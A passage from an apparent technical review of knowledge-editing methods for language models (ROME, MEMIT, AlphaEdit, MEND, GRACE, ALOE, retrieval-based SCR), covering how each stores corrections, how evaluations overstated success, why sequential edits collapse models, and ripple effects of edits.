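ROME finds the value $v$ by search. It starts with a vector and makes small adjustments until replacing the layer's output with that vector leads the model to continue "The governor of Pennsylvania is" with "Shapiro". The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Pennsylvania is a", which helps the model keep treating Pennsylvania as a state. No weights change during the search. ROME applies the formula only once it has both $k$ and $v$.

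ROME therefore chooses $v$ for its effect on the final answer, and $v$ need not resemble anything the layer held before.

### What the key leaves out

ROME's key represents the subject, not what the user asks about it. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when ROME was used to change the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain, the model's answers about his wife and other relationships also became related to Britain. These models process text from left to right, so at the last token of "Marco Reus" they have not yet processed "is a citizen of". The edited layer therefore returns the same value whatever question follows the name.

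Liu and colleagues' method instead edits at the last token of the relation, in a middle-to-late layer, after the model has processed both the name and the question. This creates the opposite problem, because prompts about different people's citizenship have similar representations there, so they add a term that pushes the edited person's key away from the others. On a test of other facts about the edited subject, the method beat earlier locate-then-edit methods by over 30%, although they designed it only for single edits.

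The same limitation could easily affect an edit that updates an outdated fact. "Pennsylvania's governor in 2019 was" and "Pennsylvania's governor today is" produce the same activations at "Pennsylvania", because the date comes later. An edit that inserts "Shapiro" at that token may therefore change both answers, unless later layers use the date to distinguish the two prompts.

ROME also edits facts in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require two separate edits. An ordinary database would need only one record for both.

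### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to write in thousands together. It stacks the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the gaps between the wanted and present values as the columns of $R$. The change to one layer is then

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

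where $C_0$ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a weight that the editor chooses. A larger weight protects old facts more strongly and fits the new ones less closely.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective in two different ways. ROME insists on an exact fit to the new fact, while MEMIT adds the error on new facts to the error on old ones and minimises the total. With the numbers from the worked example, and $C_0$ equal to $C$, MEMIT's change is

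$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0.22 & 0.89\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

This is five-ninths of ROME's change. The output for $k$ becomes about $(2.11, 1)$ instead of $(3,1)$, and the outputs for the other two keys also change five-ninths as much.

MEMIT makes up for this partial fit by editing several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J).

1. For each new fact, find a vector for the residual stream at layer 8, at the subject's last token, that would make the model give the new answer.
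2. Edit layer 3 so that it supplies about one-sixth of the difference between that vector and the present one, for all the facts at once.
3. Run the edited model again, since changing layer 3 alters what every later layer receives.
4. Edit layer 4 to supply one-fifth of the remaining difference, layer 5 to supply a quarter, and so on until layer 8 supplies whatever is left.

Meng and colleagues used this procedure, MEMIT, to write 10,000 real facts from zsRE, a set of simple factual questions, into GPT-J. The model then gave the intended answer to 96.7% of the edit prompts and 89.7% of the paraphrases. When they used ROME instead, applying one fact after another, the model gave the intended answer to only 21.0% of the edit prompts. In a separate test with false facts, ROME did well up to 10 edits but began to deteriorate at 32. With few edits, however, it generalized better than MEMIT, which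 the researchers attribute to ROME's exact fit.

Inserting 10,000 facts with MEMIT took about seven and a half hours, or under three seconds per fact. The researchers computed the target vectors one by one but note that this step could run in parallel. They first had to remove conflicting requests, because the method cannot store two answers to the same question about the same subject.

### AlphaEdit: keeping the change away from protected keys

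MEMIT allows some disturbance to old facts so that it can fit new ones better. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid this trade-off by restricting the weight change to directions that the protected keys don't use.

They collect keys for 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$, and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component. From these directions they build a projection matrix $P$. Multiplying a change by $P$ keeps the part that acts along the unused directions and removes the rest, so that

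$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

If this holds exactly, the layer returns the same values for all the protected keys however large the change is.

In the worked example, suppose the editor wants to protect $(1,0)$. The only direction left is the second one, so the whole correction has to pass through it:

$$\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for $k$ is again $(3,1)$, and the output for $(1,0)$ doesn't change. But protecting $(1,0)$ increases the shift in the output for $(0,1)$ from 1.6 under ROME to 2.

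This is an idealised version. The full formula is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R\,K_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited earlier, so that new edits don't overwrite old ones. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes. In the small example this penalty would halve the change, leaving the output for $k$ at $(2,1)$. Real keys also rarely leave a direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the protected keys use it, is below 0.01.

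AlphaEdit clearly improves on MEMIT, but its guarantee doesn't cover every fact that should stay the same. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the edited model favoured the new answer over the original one for 98.9% of the edit prompts, against 65.7% with MEMIT. For prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the unedited model preferred the true answer in 89.5% of cases and the model edited with AlphaEdit in 67.9%. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found almost the same result, 69.0%. The projection protects only the sampled keys, and a similar subject outside the sample may be in the same position as $(0,1)$ in the example.

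Suresh and Hariharan point out that the editor computes the protected directions once, from a fixed sample. Each new edit must share the remaining space with earlier ones, and they suspect this space eventually fills up.

### Does the method need a particular architecture?

ROME began as a test of the idea that MLP layers store facts, but its formula works on any matrix that turns one vector into another. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied it to Mamba, a language model that has neither attention nor MLP layers. ROME scored highly across a range of early and middle layers when applied to any one of three matrices in each layer. Its success in transformers is therefore not strong evidence that MLP layers are special.

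How the model handles the matrix's output afterwards seems to matter more. The formulas assume that the layer adds this output to the residual stream unaltered, but Google's Gemma-2 models rescale it first, a step called normalization. When Suresh and Hariharan applied AlphaEdit to the 2-billion-weight version, the model preferred the new answer for only 45% of edit prompts, compared with 99.8% for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2.5-3B. They suspect that the rescaling distorts the edit, though they didn't test this by removing the rescaling. An operator can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

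### MEND: learning how to edit

MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), replaces the formula with small networks trained to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a better edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single correction computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight to make the new answer more likely. Following it directly tends to overfit, so the model learns the new answer to the exact question but gets rephrasings wrong or changes its answers to unrelated questions.

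A gradient for one large matrix may contain 100 million numbers, which is too many for a small network to process. But for a single token it is always one column vector times one row vector:

$$\nabla_W = \delta\,u^{\top}$$

where $u$ is the input to the matrix and $\delta$ measures how its output should change. MEND's networks take in $u$ and $\delta$, about 20,000 numbers in all, and return improved versions $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$. The edit is then

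$$W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{u}^{\top}$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned step size. Like ROME's change, this has rank one for each token, but MEND learns from examples which other inputs the edit should affect.

Each training example contains a correction, a rephrased question and an unrelated question. The software applies the proposed edit, then measures how badly the edited model fails to give the new answer to the rephrased question and how much its predictions for the unrelated question have changed. It then adjusts the editing networks to reduce both errors. Training takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with over 10 billion weights, and later edits are very fast. In the tests of MEMIT described above, MEND applied 10,000 edits in 98 seconds, though the edits had almost no effect on the model's answers.

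MEND's main weakness is that it computes each edit separately and then adds them together. In a small question-answering model, the success rate was 98% for one edit, 89% for 25 made at once and 67% for 125. A single edit can also change answers it should leave alone. After Mitchell and colleagues corrected a model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico, it also named him as the vice president.

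### Memories added to the model

The methods described so far change weights that the model also uses for other facts. Other methods store corrections separately and determine, for each input, whether to apply them.

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a codebook to one layer and leave all the original weights unchanged. Each entry has three parts:

- The key is the activation vector that reached the layer when the model made the mistake.
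- The value is a replacement for the layer's output, trained until the model gives the right answer.
- The radius determines how close a new activation must be to the key for the entry to apply.

For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the input lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output at the last token of the prompt. Otherwise the layer works as before. If a new correction falls near an existing entry with the same answer, GRACE enlarges the existing radius to cover it. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys, so that a correction about Pennsylvania doesn't apply to questions about Ohio.

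In one experiment, GRACE stored 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model in 137 entries. The model retained them almost perfectly, and its score on its original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Removing an entry should undo its corrections without changing the rest of the model.

It is hard to choose a radius large enough to include rephrasings of a question but small enough to exclude unrelated questions. GRACE relies on questions with the same meaning producing nearby activations, and often they don't. When *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) tested GRACE on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the models gave the new answer to almost none of the rephrased questions.

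*WISE* (2024) describes an "impossible triangle", in which continual editing methods struggle to achieve reliability, generalization and locality at the same time. It stores edits in a side memory, a separate set of weights, and a router sends each question either there or to the original weights. WISE also merges separately edited sets of weights into one. Trained weights might generalize better to new wordings than GRACE's list of individual entries, but they make it harder to see what each correction does.

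ALOE, a method from September 2026, builds the decision into the MLP layer itself. Li and colleagues separate two parts of an edit, the "write", which carries the new fact, and the "address", which determines when it applies. In ROME the row vector $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$ already works as a kind of address, but it rarely switches off completely, which is why the other keys in the worked example shifted. ALOE puts a gate on each edit:

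$$\text{output} = Wh + \sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i$$

Here $h$ is the input to the matrix, $u_i$ is the write for edit $i$, and $g_i(h)$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on how well the direction of $h$ matches a learned address, and it is exactly zero when the match falls below a threshold. If the address in the worked example points along $k$, the match is 1 for $k$ and about 0.71 for each of the other two keys, so a threshold of 0.9 would leave the outputs for those two unchanged.

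ALOE learns its addresses from paraphrases that should open the gate and from questions that should keep it closed, some unrelated and some about the same subject. This deals with the problem that Liu and colleagues found in ROME. With 839 to 1,301 edits in each model, ALOE gave the intended answer to at least 95.5% of the edit prompts and kept at least 98.1% of unrelated answers stable.

ALOE gave the new answer to only 22–47% of rephrased questions, and AlphaEdit often did much better on these. In one of the models, the average gate value was 0.86 for the original prompts and 0.057 for rephrasings, so most rephrasings never activated the edit. ALOE is good at leaving other answers alone mainly because its edits are narrow, but that narrowness is a serious weakness when a correction has to work however a user asks the question.

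### Retrieval of corrected statements

SCR, short for Selective Contextual Reasoning, keeps corrections as ordinary sentences. It is the simple retrieval method that outperformed weight editing in the comparison by Ren and colleagues. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how it selects a correction:

1. A retriever compares the user's question with every stored statement and picks the few closest in meaning.
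2. The language model checks these statements and selects the most relevant one, or none.
3. If it has selected a statement, the model answers with that statement in its prompt. Otherwise it answers from its own weights.

*Knowledge Updating?* (2025) introduced the method, in which the final prompt combines the question, the chosen statement and an instruction on how to use that statement. To correct the model's answer about who governs Pennsylvania, an operator would add one sentence to the collection, and could later revise or delete it. The sentence can include a date, which would help the model keep "Wolf" as the answer for 2019.

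The relevance check matters because a statement can be worded like the question without answering it. A search for Ohio's governor might well return the sentence about Pennsylvania, which the model can then reject. SCR can still fail if the retriever misses the right statement, or if the model relies on what it learned in training instead of the retrieved text.

Ren and colleagues found that storing a sentence is the fastest way to make an edit, followed by storing activations, and that changing weights is the slowest. The order is roughly reversed for answering questions, which takes the most resources with stored sentences and the least with changed weights.

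### What each method assumes about storage

| Method | Where the correction sits | When it affects an answer | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One matrix in one layer | In proportion to an input's overlap with the subject's key | The matrix works as a memory that looks up facts by subject |
| MEMIT | Matrices in several layers | As for ROME, at each edited layer | Several layers build up a fact together |
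| AlphaEdit | As for MEMIT | Through directions that protected keys barely use | A sample of keys covers what must stay the same and leaves room for new facts |
| MEND | Matrices in chosen layers, usually the last few | To a degree learned from example edits | Good edits follow a pattern, and future edits resemble the training examples |
| GRACE | A codebook attached to one layer | When an activation lies within a stored radius | Questions with the same meaning produce nearby activations |
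| WISE | A side memory | When the router selects it | New facts can be stored apart from old ones |
| ALOE | Gated additions inside one layer | When the gate for that edit opens | Training can find a direction shared by all wordings of a question |
| SCR | A collection of sentences | When the model accepts a retrieved sentence as relevant | The model follows the text it is given, wherever the old fact is stored |

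Only ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit rely on assumptions about where facts are stored, and even they need little more than a matrix that information about the subject passes through. MEND usually edits the last few layers, well after the middle layers that tracing identified, and still succeeds with single facts.

### Why the early scores were so high

In the original tests of ROME, 99.8% of edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded on zsRE. To check for damage, the researchers asked each edited model one randomly chosen unrelated question. The unedited model answered 24.2% of these questions correctly, and the edited models answered between 23.2% and 24.9% correctly, depending on the editing method. Meng and colleagues warn that this measure isn't sensitive to damage, because an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects.

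Earlier tests were also easy because the replacement answers were often ones to which the model already assigned a high probability. In MEND's question-answering tests, for example, they came from the top-ranked predictions of a similar model. Meng and colleagues therefore created CounterFact, a considerably harder set of 21,919 false statements paired with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL succeeded on 100% of the edit prompts but preserved only 40.4% of the answers about similar subjects. ROME also reached 100% and preserved 75.4%, close to the unedited model's score of 78.1%.

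However, CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one. If an edit gave the new answer, "Shapiro", a probability of 2% and the old answer, "Wolf", 1%, it would pass, although the model would probably output something else. The researchers also edited one fact at a time, in one direction and with short prompts.

Some problems appear only when people read what the edited model writes. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with a restrained form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's scores for edit success and paraphrases almost exactly, yet the edited models often produced incoherent text. The researchers couldn't tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.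 When Ren and colleagues let models write their answers freely, every weight-editing method fell well short of the near-perfect results reported earlier, even after a single edit.

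## Do edited facts hold up in realistic use?

Edited facts hold up much worse in ordinary question answering than the early scores suggested. A single edit often works, but after hundreds or thousands of edits, most weight-editing methods ruin the model, and keeping the corrections as text is usually more reliable. The most promising exception is a form of fine-tuning that makes little use of interpretability.

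### Correcting real mistakes

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editing can correct mistakes a model actually makes. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions and answers drawn from three widely used question-answering datasets. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (answer: Horacio Coppola). For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered wrongly, edited in the right answer and asked again. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so the edits couldn't interfere with one another.

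Reported success rates in earlier tests were about 96%. On QAEdit, six methods averaged 38.5% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that changes only the weights in one chosen part of the model, did best at 61.1%, followed by ROME (58.5%), MEMIT (55.2%), MEND (33.3%), WISE (21.6%) and GRACE (1.2%). Fine-tuning, which many editing papers treat as a weak baseline, did slightly better than the methods designed around how a model stores facts.

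Most of the drop comes from the change in scoring, and little of it from the new questions. The average across three models on the new QAEdit questions was 95.6% under the old scoring. Realistic scoring lowered the average on the older zsRE questions from 95.6% to 43.8%.

### How the old scoring inflated success

The older tests relied on teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct answer piece by piece while testing it. Suppose an operator edits a model to answer "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the edited model, left to itself, would write "Wilhelm Wien", the name of a later winner. Teacher forcing works like this (with words standing in for tokens):

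1. The model sees the question and predicts "Wilhelm", which is right.
2. It sees the question followed by "Wilhelm" and predicts "Wien", which is wrong.
3. The scoring software discards "Wien" and supplies "Conrad". The model now predicts "Röntgen", which is right.

The edit scores two out of three, although a user would have read the wrong name.

The older tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues report a case in which an edited model answered the Nobel question with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Cut off after three words, this answer would be marked correct. Another answer, to a question about when April Fools' Day ends, was "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which passes if only "April 1st" is scored.

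The researchers measured these effects on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table combines several of their experiments, and each row adds one change to those in the rows above it.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions in earlier work | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
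| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model marks the whole answer right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Letting the model decide where to stop lowered ROME's score by 22.7 percentage points, more than the other three changes combined. Some of this drop is arguably a formatting problem, since an operator could remove repeated names with a simple filter, but a filter can't easily tell that the end of the April Fools' answer is false. GRACE's drop in the second row also matters in practice, because deployed models usually receive instructions before the user's question.

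### Many edits in a row

A deployed model needs more than one correction, so Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another to each of three models. Average success fell to about 10%, and to below 3% if FT-M, which scored 40.5%, is excluded. FT-M also badly damaged performance on unrelated questions, where it scored between 0.4% and 20%, depending on the model. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged, scored 100% on those questions.

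Later edits also undid earlier ones. When the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 corrections in five batches, the first batch worked well initially but deteriorated sharply as they added the others.

Ren and colleagues traced this decline in more detail. They tested nine methods that change or add weights, along with GRACE and the retrieval method SCR, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models wrote their answers freely and a larger model marked them. (People who checked 250 of its judgements agreed with 96%.) On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the methods failed at very different points:

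- MEND's reliability was only 18% after one edit and zero after ten.
- ROME's fell from 80% after one edit to 43% after 20 and 2% after 50.
- MEMIT's was still 71% after 500 edits, but zero after 1,000.
- AlphaEdit's fell slowly, from 83% after one edit to 74% after 1,000.

MEMIT's sudden failure is especially worrying for operators because a trial with 500 corrections would have given little warning of it. AlphaEdit is much more robust on this model, but it did poorly on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. On those models, its reliability on zsRE was between 24% and 51% for single edits and almost zero after a long sequence of edits, at both settings tested.

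### Editing compared with retrieval

The table compares SCR with GRACE and three weight-editing methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after Ren and colleagues applied all 1,000-plus edits in their zsRE set.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
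| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% | 19.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 35.5% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% | 55.6% |

The locality column shows the percentage of answers to unrelated questions that match the dataset's reference answers. The unedited model scores only 14.3%, so AlphaEdit's 8.4% means that it lost about two-fifths of a small number of correct answers, not that it changed 92% of unrelated answers. The damage is easier to see on ELKEN, a dataset about events, where the unedited model scores 56.7% on unrelated questions. After a sequence of edits, the score fell to 20.0% with AlphaEdit and 50.9% with SCR.

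Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, show that reference answers are a poor way to measure locality. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions, and only about 33% of its responses agreed with the reference answers. Under teacher forcing, the model scored 40.6% on the questions where it agreed and 37.6% on those where it didn't, so the score barely depends on whether the model can answer the question correctly. They recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without using reference answers.

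Ren and colleagues also compared answers to unrelated questions with the unedited model's wording. After a sequence of edits, AlphaEdit left 1.3% of these answers word for word the same, SCR left 46.0% and GRACE left 100%. A reworded answer can still be correct, but retrieval clearly affects some questions it should leave alone. With Llama-2-7B-Chat and a second set of facts, SCR lowered the locality score from 29.7% to 11.6%.

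SCR had a higher average than every weight-changing method in these comparisons, but for single edits to Qwen3-14B, ROME gave the intended answer to 68.5% of the edit prompts and SCR to 49.3%. SCR did better on rephrased questions, with 58.4% against 45.4%. Combining retrieval with weight changes didn't help much. A model that MEMIT had ruined still scored zero after retrieval was added, and AlphaEdit with retrieval averaged 48.6%, below the 55.7% for retrieval alone in the same experiment.

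Many of these edits are invented facts, and a thousand edits is few for a service that has to stay current. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) instead used real changes between successive versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024. They turned these changes into 506,035 question-answer pairs. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's within 10,000 updates. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA matched or beat the specialised editors.

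Retrieval did best by a wide margin. After all the updates, the model with retrieval correctly answered nearly every original question, 78.6% of rephrased questions, and 66.2% of questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or detective. But retrieval barely helped with questions that combine two facts. Accuracy on rephrased questions about older updates also fell as the collection of updates grew, because the search returned more irrelevant entries.

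### Editing time and answering time

Weight editing does allow faster answers. Ren and colleagues measured about 14 seconds per AlphaEdit edit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.83 seconds per answer afterwards. Storing a sentence for SCR took almost no time, but each answer took 1.75 seconds with 1,000 stored corrections.

A thousand AlphaEdit edits would therefore take nearly four hours and then save 0.92 seconds per answer. On these figures, the time saved would match the time spent editing after roughly 15,000 answers. A busy service could reach that within a day, but an internal tool with a few users might not reach it before the facts changed again. AlphaEdit's faster answers were also less accurate, with a reliability of 74.0%, compared with 84.8% for SCR. Thede and colleagues found a similar slowdown from retrieval on a much larger scale, with answering time at most doubling after half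 a million updates.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives an old fact more chances to reappear. Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. After sequential editing on zsRE, AlphaEdit averaged 24.16% across the four measures and SCR averaged 60.19%, compared with 6.47% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit had averaged 35.48% on the ordinary Llama model.

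In one example, an edit succeeded at first and then failed. The researchers edited the model to say that the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, was Dagobert. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", as intended, so a test that checked only the first word would have recorded a success. The model then wrote "Wait, no", decided that Eteocles was a king of the Franks, and concluded that his father was Clovis I.

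This edit was false, and a reasoning model might be less likely to abandon a true correction that fits the other facts it has learned. But it could still abandon a correction to an outdated fact. A model edited to name Josh Shapiro as governor of Pennsylvania may still hold many related facts about Tom Wolf's time in office, and could conclude from them that Wolf is still governor.

### Why repeated editing ruins a model

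Ren and colleagues suggest that even a small edit can be large compared with the faintest signals in a model. They recorded a layer's activations for 100,000 texts and described them using perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. Some directions carry a strong signal and others almost none. For direction $k$, they compare an edit's effect with the usual signal:

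$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $c_k$ is the change the edit causes along the direction, and $\sigma_k$ is the direction's singular value, which measures its total signal over all inputs. The typical signal on one input is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$, so $R_k$ is the change divided by the typical signal.

In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 504.9 and the smallest is 0.00012. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 316 for 100,000 inputs, gives a typical signal of about 1.6 in the strongest direction and 0.0000004 in the weakest. If an edit shifts the activations by 0.01 along each, the ratio of shift to signal, $R_k$, is about 0.006 in the strongest direction, where the shift hardly matters, and about 26,000 in the weakest, where it far exceeds the signal. If every edit shifted the activations in the same direction, the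 ratio would grow in proportion to the number of edits. Later layers depend on how activations are arranged relative to one another, so the researchers expect such distortions to spread through the model.

The argument makes three assumptions:

- Some directions carry very little signal.
- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation of its effect.
- The directions themselves stay roughly where they were.

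The measurements support the first, and mostly support the second for single edits in models like Llama. The third is doubtful. After one AlphaEdit edit, the similarity score for the top 2,000 directions in layer 30 was 0.003, where 1 would mean no change. It returned to 0.94 after the second edit, so the score may be partly noise. The paper presents the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis and treats stable directions as an idealisation.

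A large ratio $R_k$ also doesn't reliably predict harm. After a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, $R_k$ was above 1 in over 99.9% of directions in most of the measured layers, yet the model could still answer questions. With MEND, it was above 1 in at most 14 of 4,096 directions in the edited layers, yet MEND collapsed first. Reliability correlated weakly with the ratios for AlphaEdit. For ROME and MEMIT, it fell as the ratios rose, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.96, but reliability and the ratios both change as edits accumulate, so they would probably correlate even if neither caused the other.

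*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the collapse to damage to the strongest directions, measured in the weights rather than the activations. The researchers split the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B into components ordered by strength. Keeping only the strongest components, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on general language tasks. Random changes of a fixed size did the most harm when they affected the strongest components and very little when they affected the weakest.

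They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Edit success and general ability held up for about ten rounds but had almost vanished by the last. Over the same period, the strongest directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their starting orientation.

Both accounts can be partly right, since a model's weights and activations are different things. But Zhang and colleagues have better evidence for their account because they also tested a remedy. Their filter, REVIVE, removes the part of each edit that touches the strongest components. With this filter, MEMIT scored 83.45% on edit prompts after 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, whereas MEMIT without it degraded rapidly. If disturbing weak directions were the main cause of collapse, confining edits to the weaker components should not have helped so much. However, earlier editing papers used the same kind of score, and the model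 might do worse when it writes its answers freely.

### The case for editing weights

Ren and colleagues argue against dismissing weight editing entirely, and some of their results support that position. Single edits do much less harm than long sequences, particularly with AlphaEdit. The reasoning model scored 15.5% on unrelated zsRE questions before editing, 13.5% after one AlphaEdit edit, and 3.0% after one ROME edit. AlphaEdit also largely preserved the model's reasoning. The model averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems before editing and 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. With ROME, the average was 50.7% after ten edits and zero after 100. An operator with a few urgent corrections and a suitable model could therefore reasonably consider AlphaEdit.

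Newer weight-editing methods may also generalize better than some memory-based methods, which store corrections separately. When edits came from longer passages, *ManiEdit* (2026) scored higher on rephrased questions than GRACE and two other memory-based methods in 17 of 18 comparisons. But GRACE has always handled rephrasings poorly, so outscoring it is much easier than outscoring a method that retrieves sentences.

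The best results come from changing how the model is fine-tuned. Earlier editing papers trained the model on one correction until it had learned it, then moved on to the next, so later corrections overwrote earlier ones. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the QAEdit paper, instead goes through the whole list several times, as in ordinary training. With 1,000 zsRE corrections to Llama-3-8B, this change alone raised FT-M's reliability from 75.3% to 99.7%, and its success on rephrasings from 67.2% to 91.8%. Training on several corrections at once also reduced the damage to general abilities.

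The researchers then tried training at 160 locations in Llama-3-8B to find the best one. Almost every location gave near-perfect reliability, which fits the earlier finding that an editor can write a new fact into many different places. They therefore chose mainly by how well the model kept its general abilities. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, needed no causal tracing. After 3,000 zsRE edits, the model gave the right answer to 99.0% of edit prompts and 75.8% of rephrasings, compared with 64.5% and 40.6% for AlphaEdit. The edited model scored 57.0 on general tasks, compared with 57.3 for the unedited model. The models wrote these answers freely, so teacher forcing doesn't explain the high scores.

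This study also edited Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion weights, whereas most editing tests use models with 7 to 14 billion. After 100,000 edits, reliability was 99.8%. Success on rephrasings was lower, at 57.6%, and the general score fell from 64.84 to 62.54. The researchers adapted their choice of layer from the 7-billion-weight version because searching for the best layer at this size would have taken too much computation.

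LocFT-BF shows that repeated changes to the weights don't have to ruin a model, but it provides little evidence that a fact can be found and repaired in place. The method works much like ordinary fine-tuning on a list of corrections, restricted to one part of the network. To add a correction without overwriting the others, the operator keeps the whole list and trains on it again, either immediately or after collecting a small batch. Success on rephrasings can be as low as 11.8%, the result for Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the method with retrieval or separately test whether facts close to the edited ones survived, so an operator would need to check both before choosing it over a list of sentences.

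## Does the rest of what the model says change to fit an edited fact?

An edited model's other answers mostly do not change to fit the new fact if the model has to answer immediately. Recent models do much better when they can write out intermediate steps, but edits also change related answers that should have stayed the same.

Suppose an operator edits a model to name Josh Shapiro instead of Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania. Several other answers then need to change. The governor's wife is now Lori Shapiro, not Frances Wolf, and the governor's predecessor is Wolf, not Tom Corbett. Other answers need to stay the same. Wolf is still married to Frances Wolf, and he was governor in 2019.

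### Early tests of ripple effects

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the term "ripple effects" for the changes that an edit implies. Their test set, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which the table illustrates using the governor of Pennsylvania as an example.

| Criterion | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
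|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | What office does Josh Shapiro hold? | Governor of Pennsylvania |
| Compositionality I | Who is married to the governor of Pennsylvania? | Lori Shapiro |
| Compositionality II | Who governs the state where the Liberty Bell hangs? | Josh Shapiro |
| Subject aliasing | Who governs the Keystone State? | Josh Shapiro |
| Preservation | Who else has governed Pennsylvania? | Wolf and earlier governors, as before |
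| Relation specificity | What is the capital of Pennsylvania? | Harrisburg, as before |

The edits included 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. A question counted only if the edit itself had worked and the model had already known the relevant answer. Even so, models edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND answered only 38–66% of the questions correctly on average, depending on the model. They did well on questions that used aliases, but GPT-2 kept only 34–39% of its answers about the subject's other properties. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on LLaMA-7B.

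In most failures, the edit changed what the model said about related facts without making it consistent with the edited fact. Among 200 failures with ROME on LLaMA-7B, the model gave the old answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and wrote something wrong or irrelevant in the rest.

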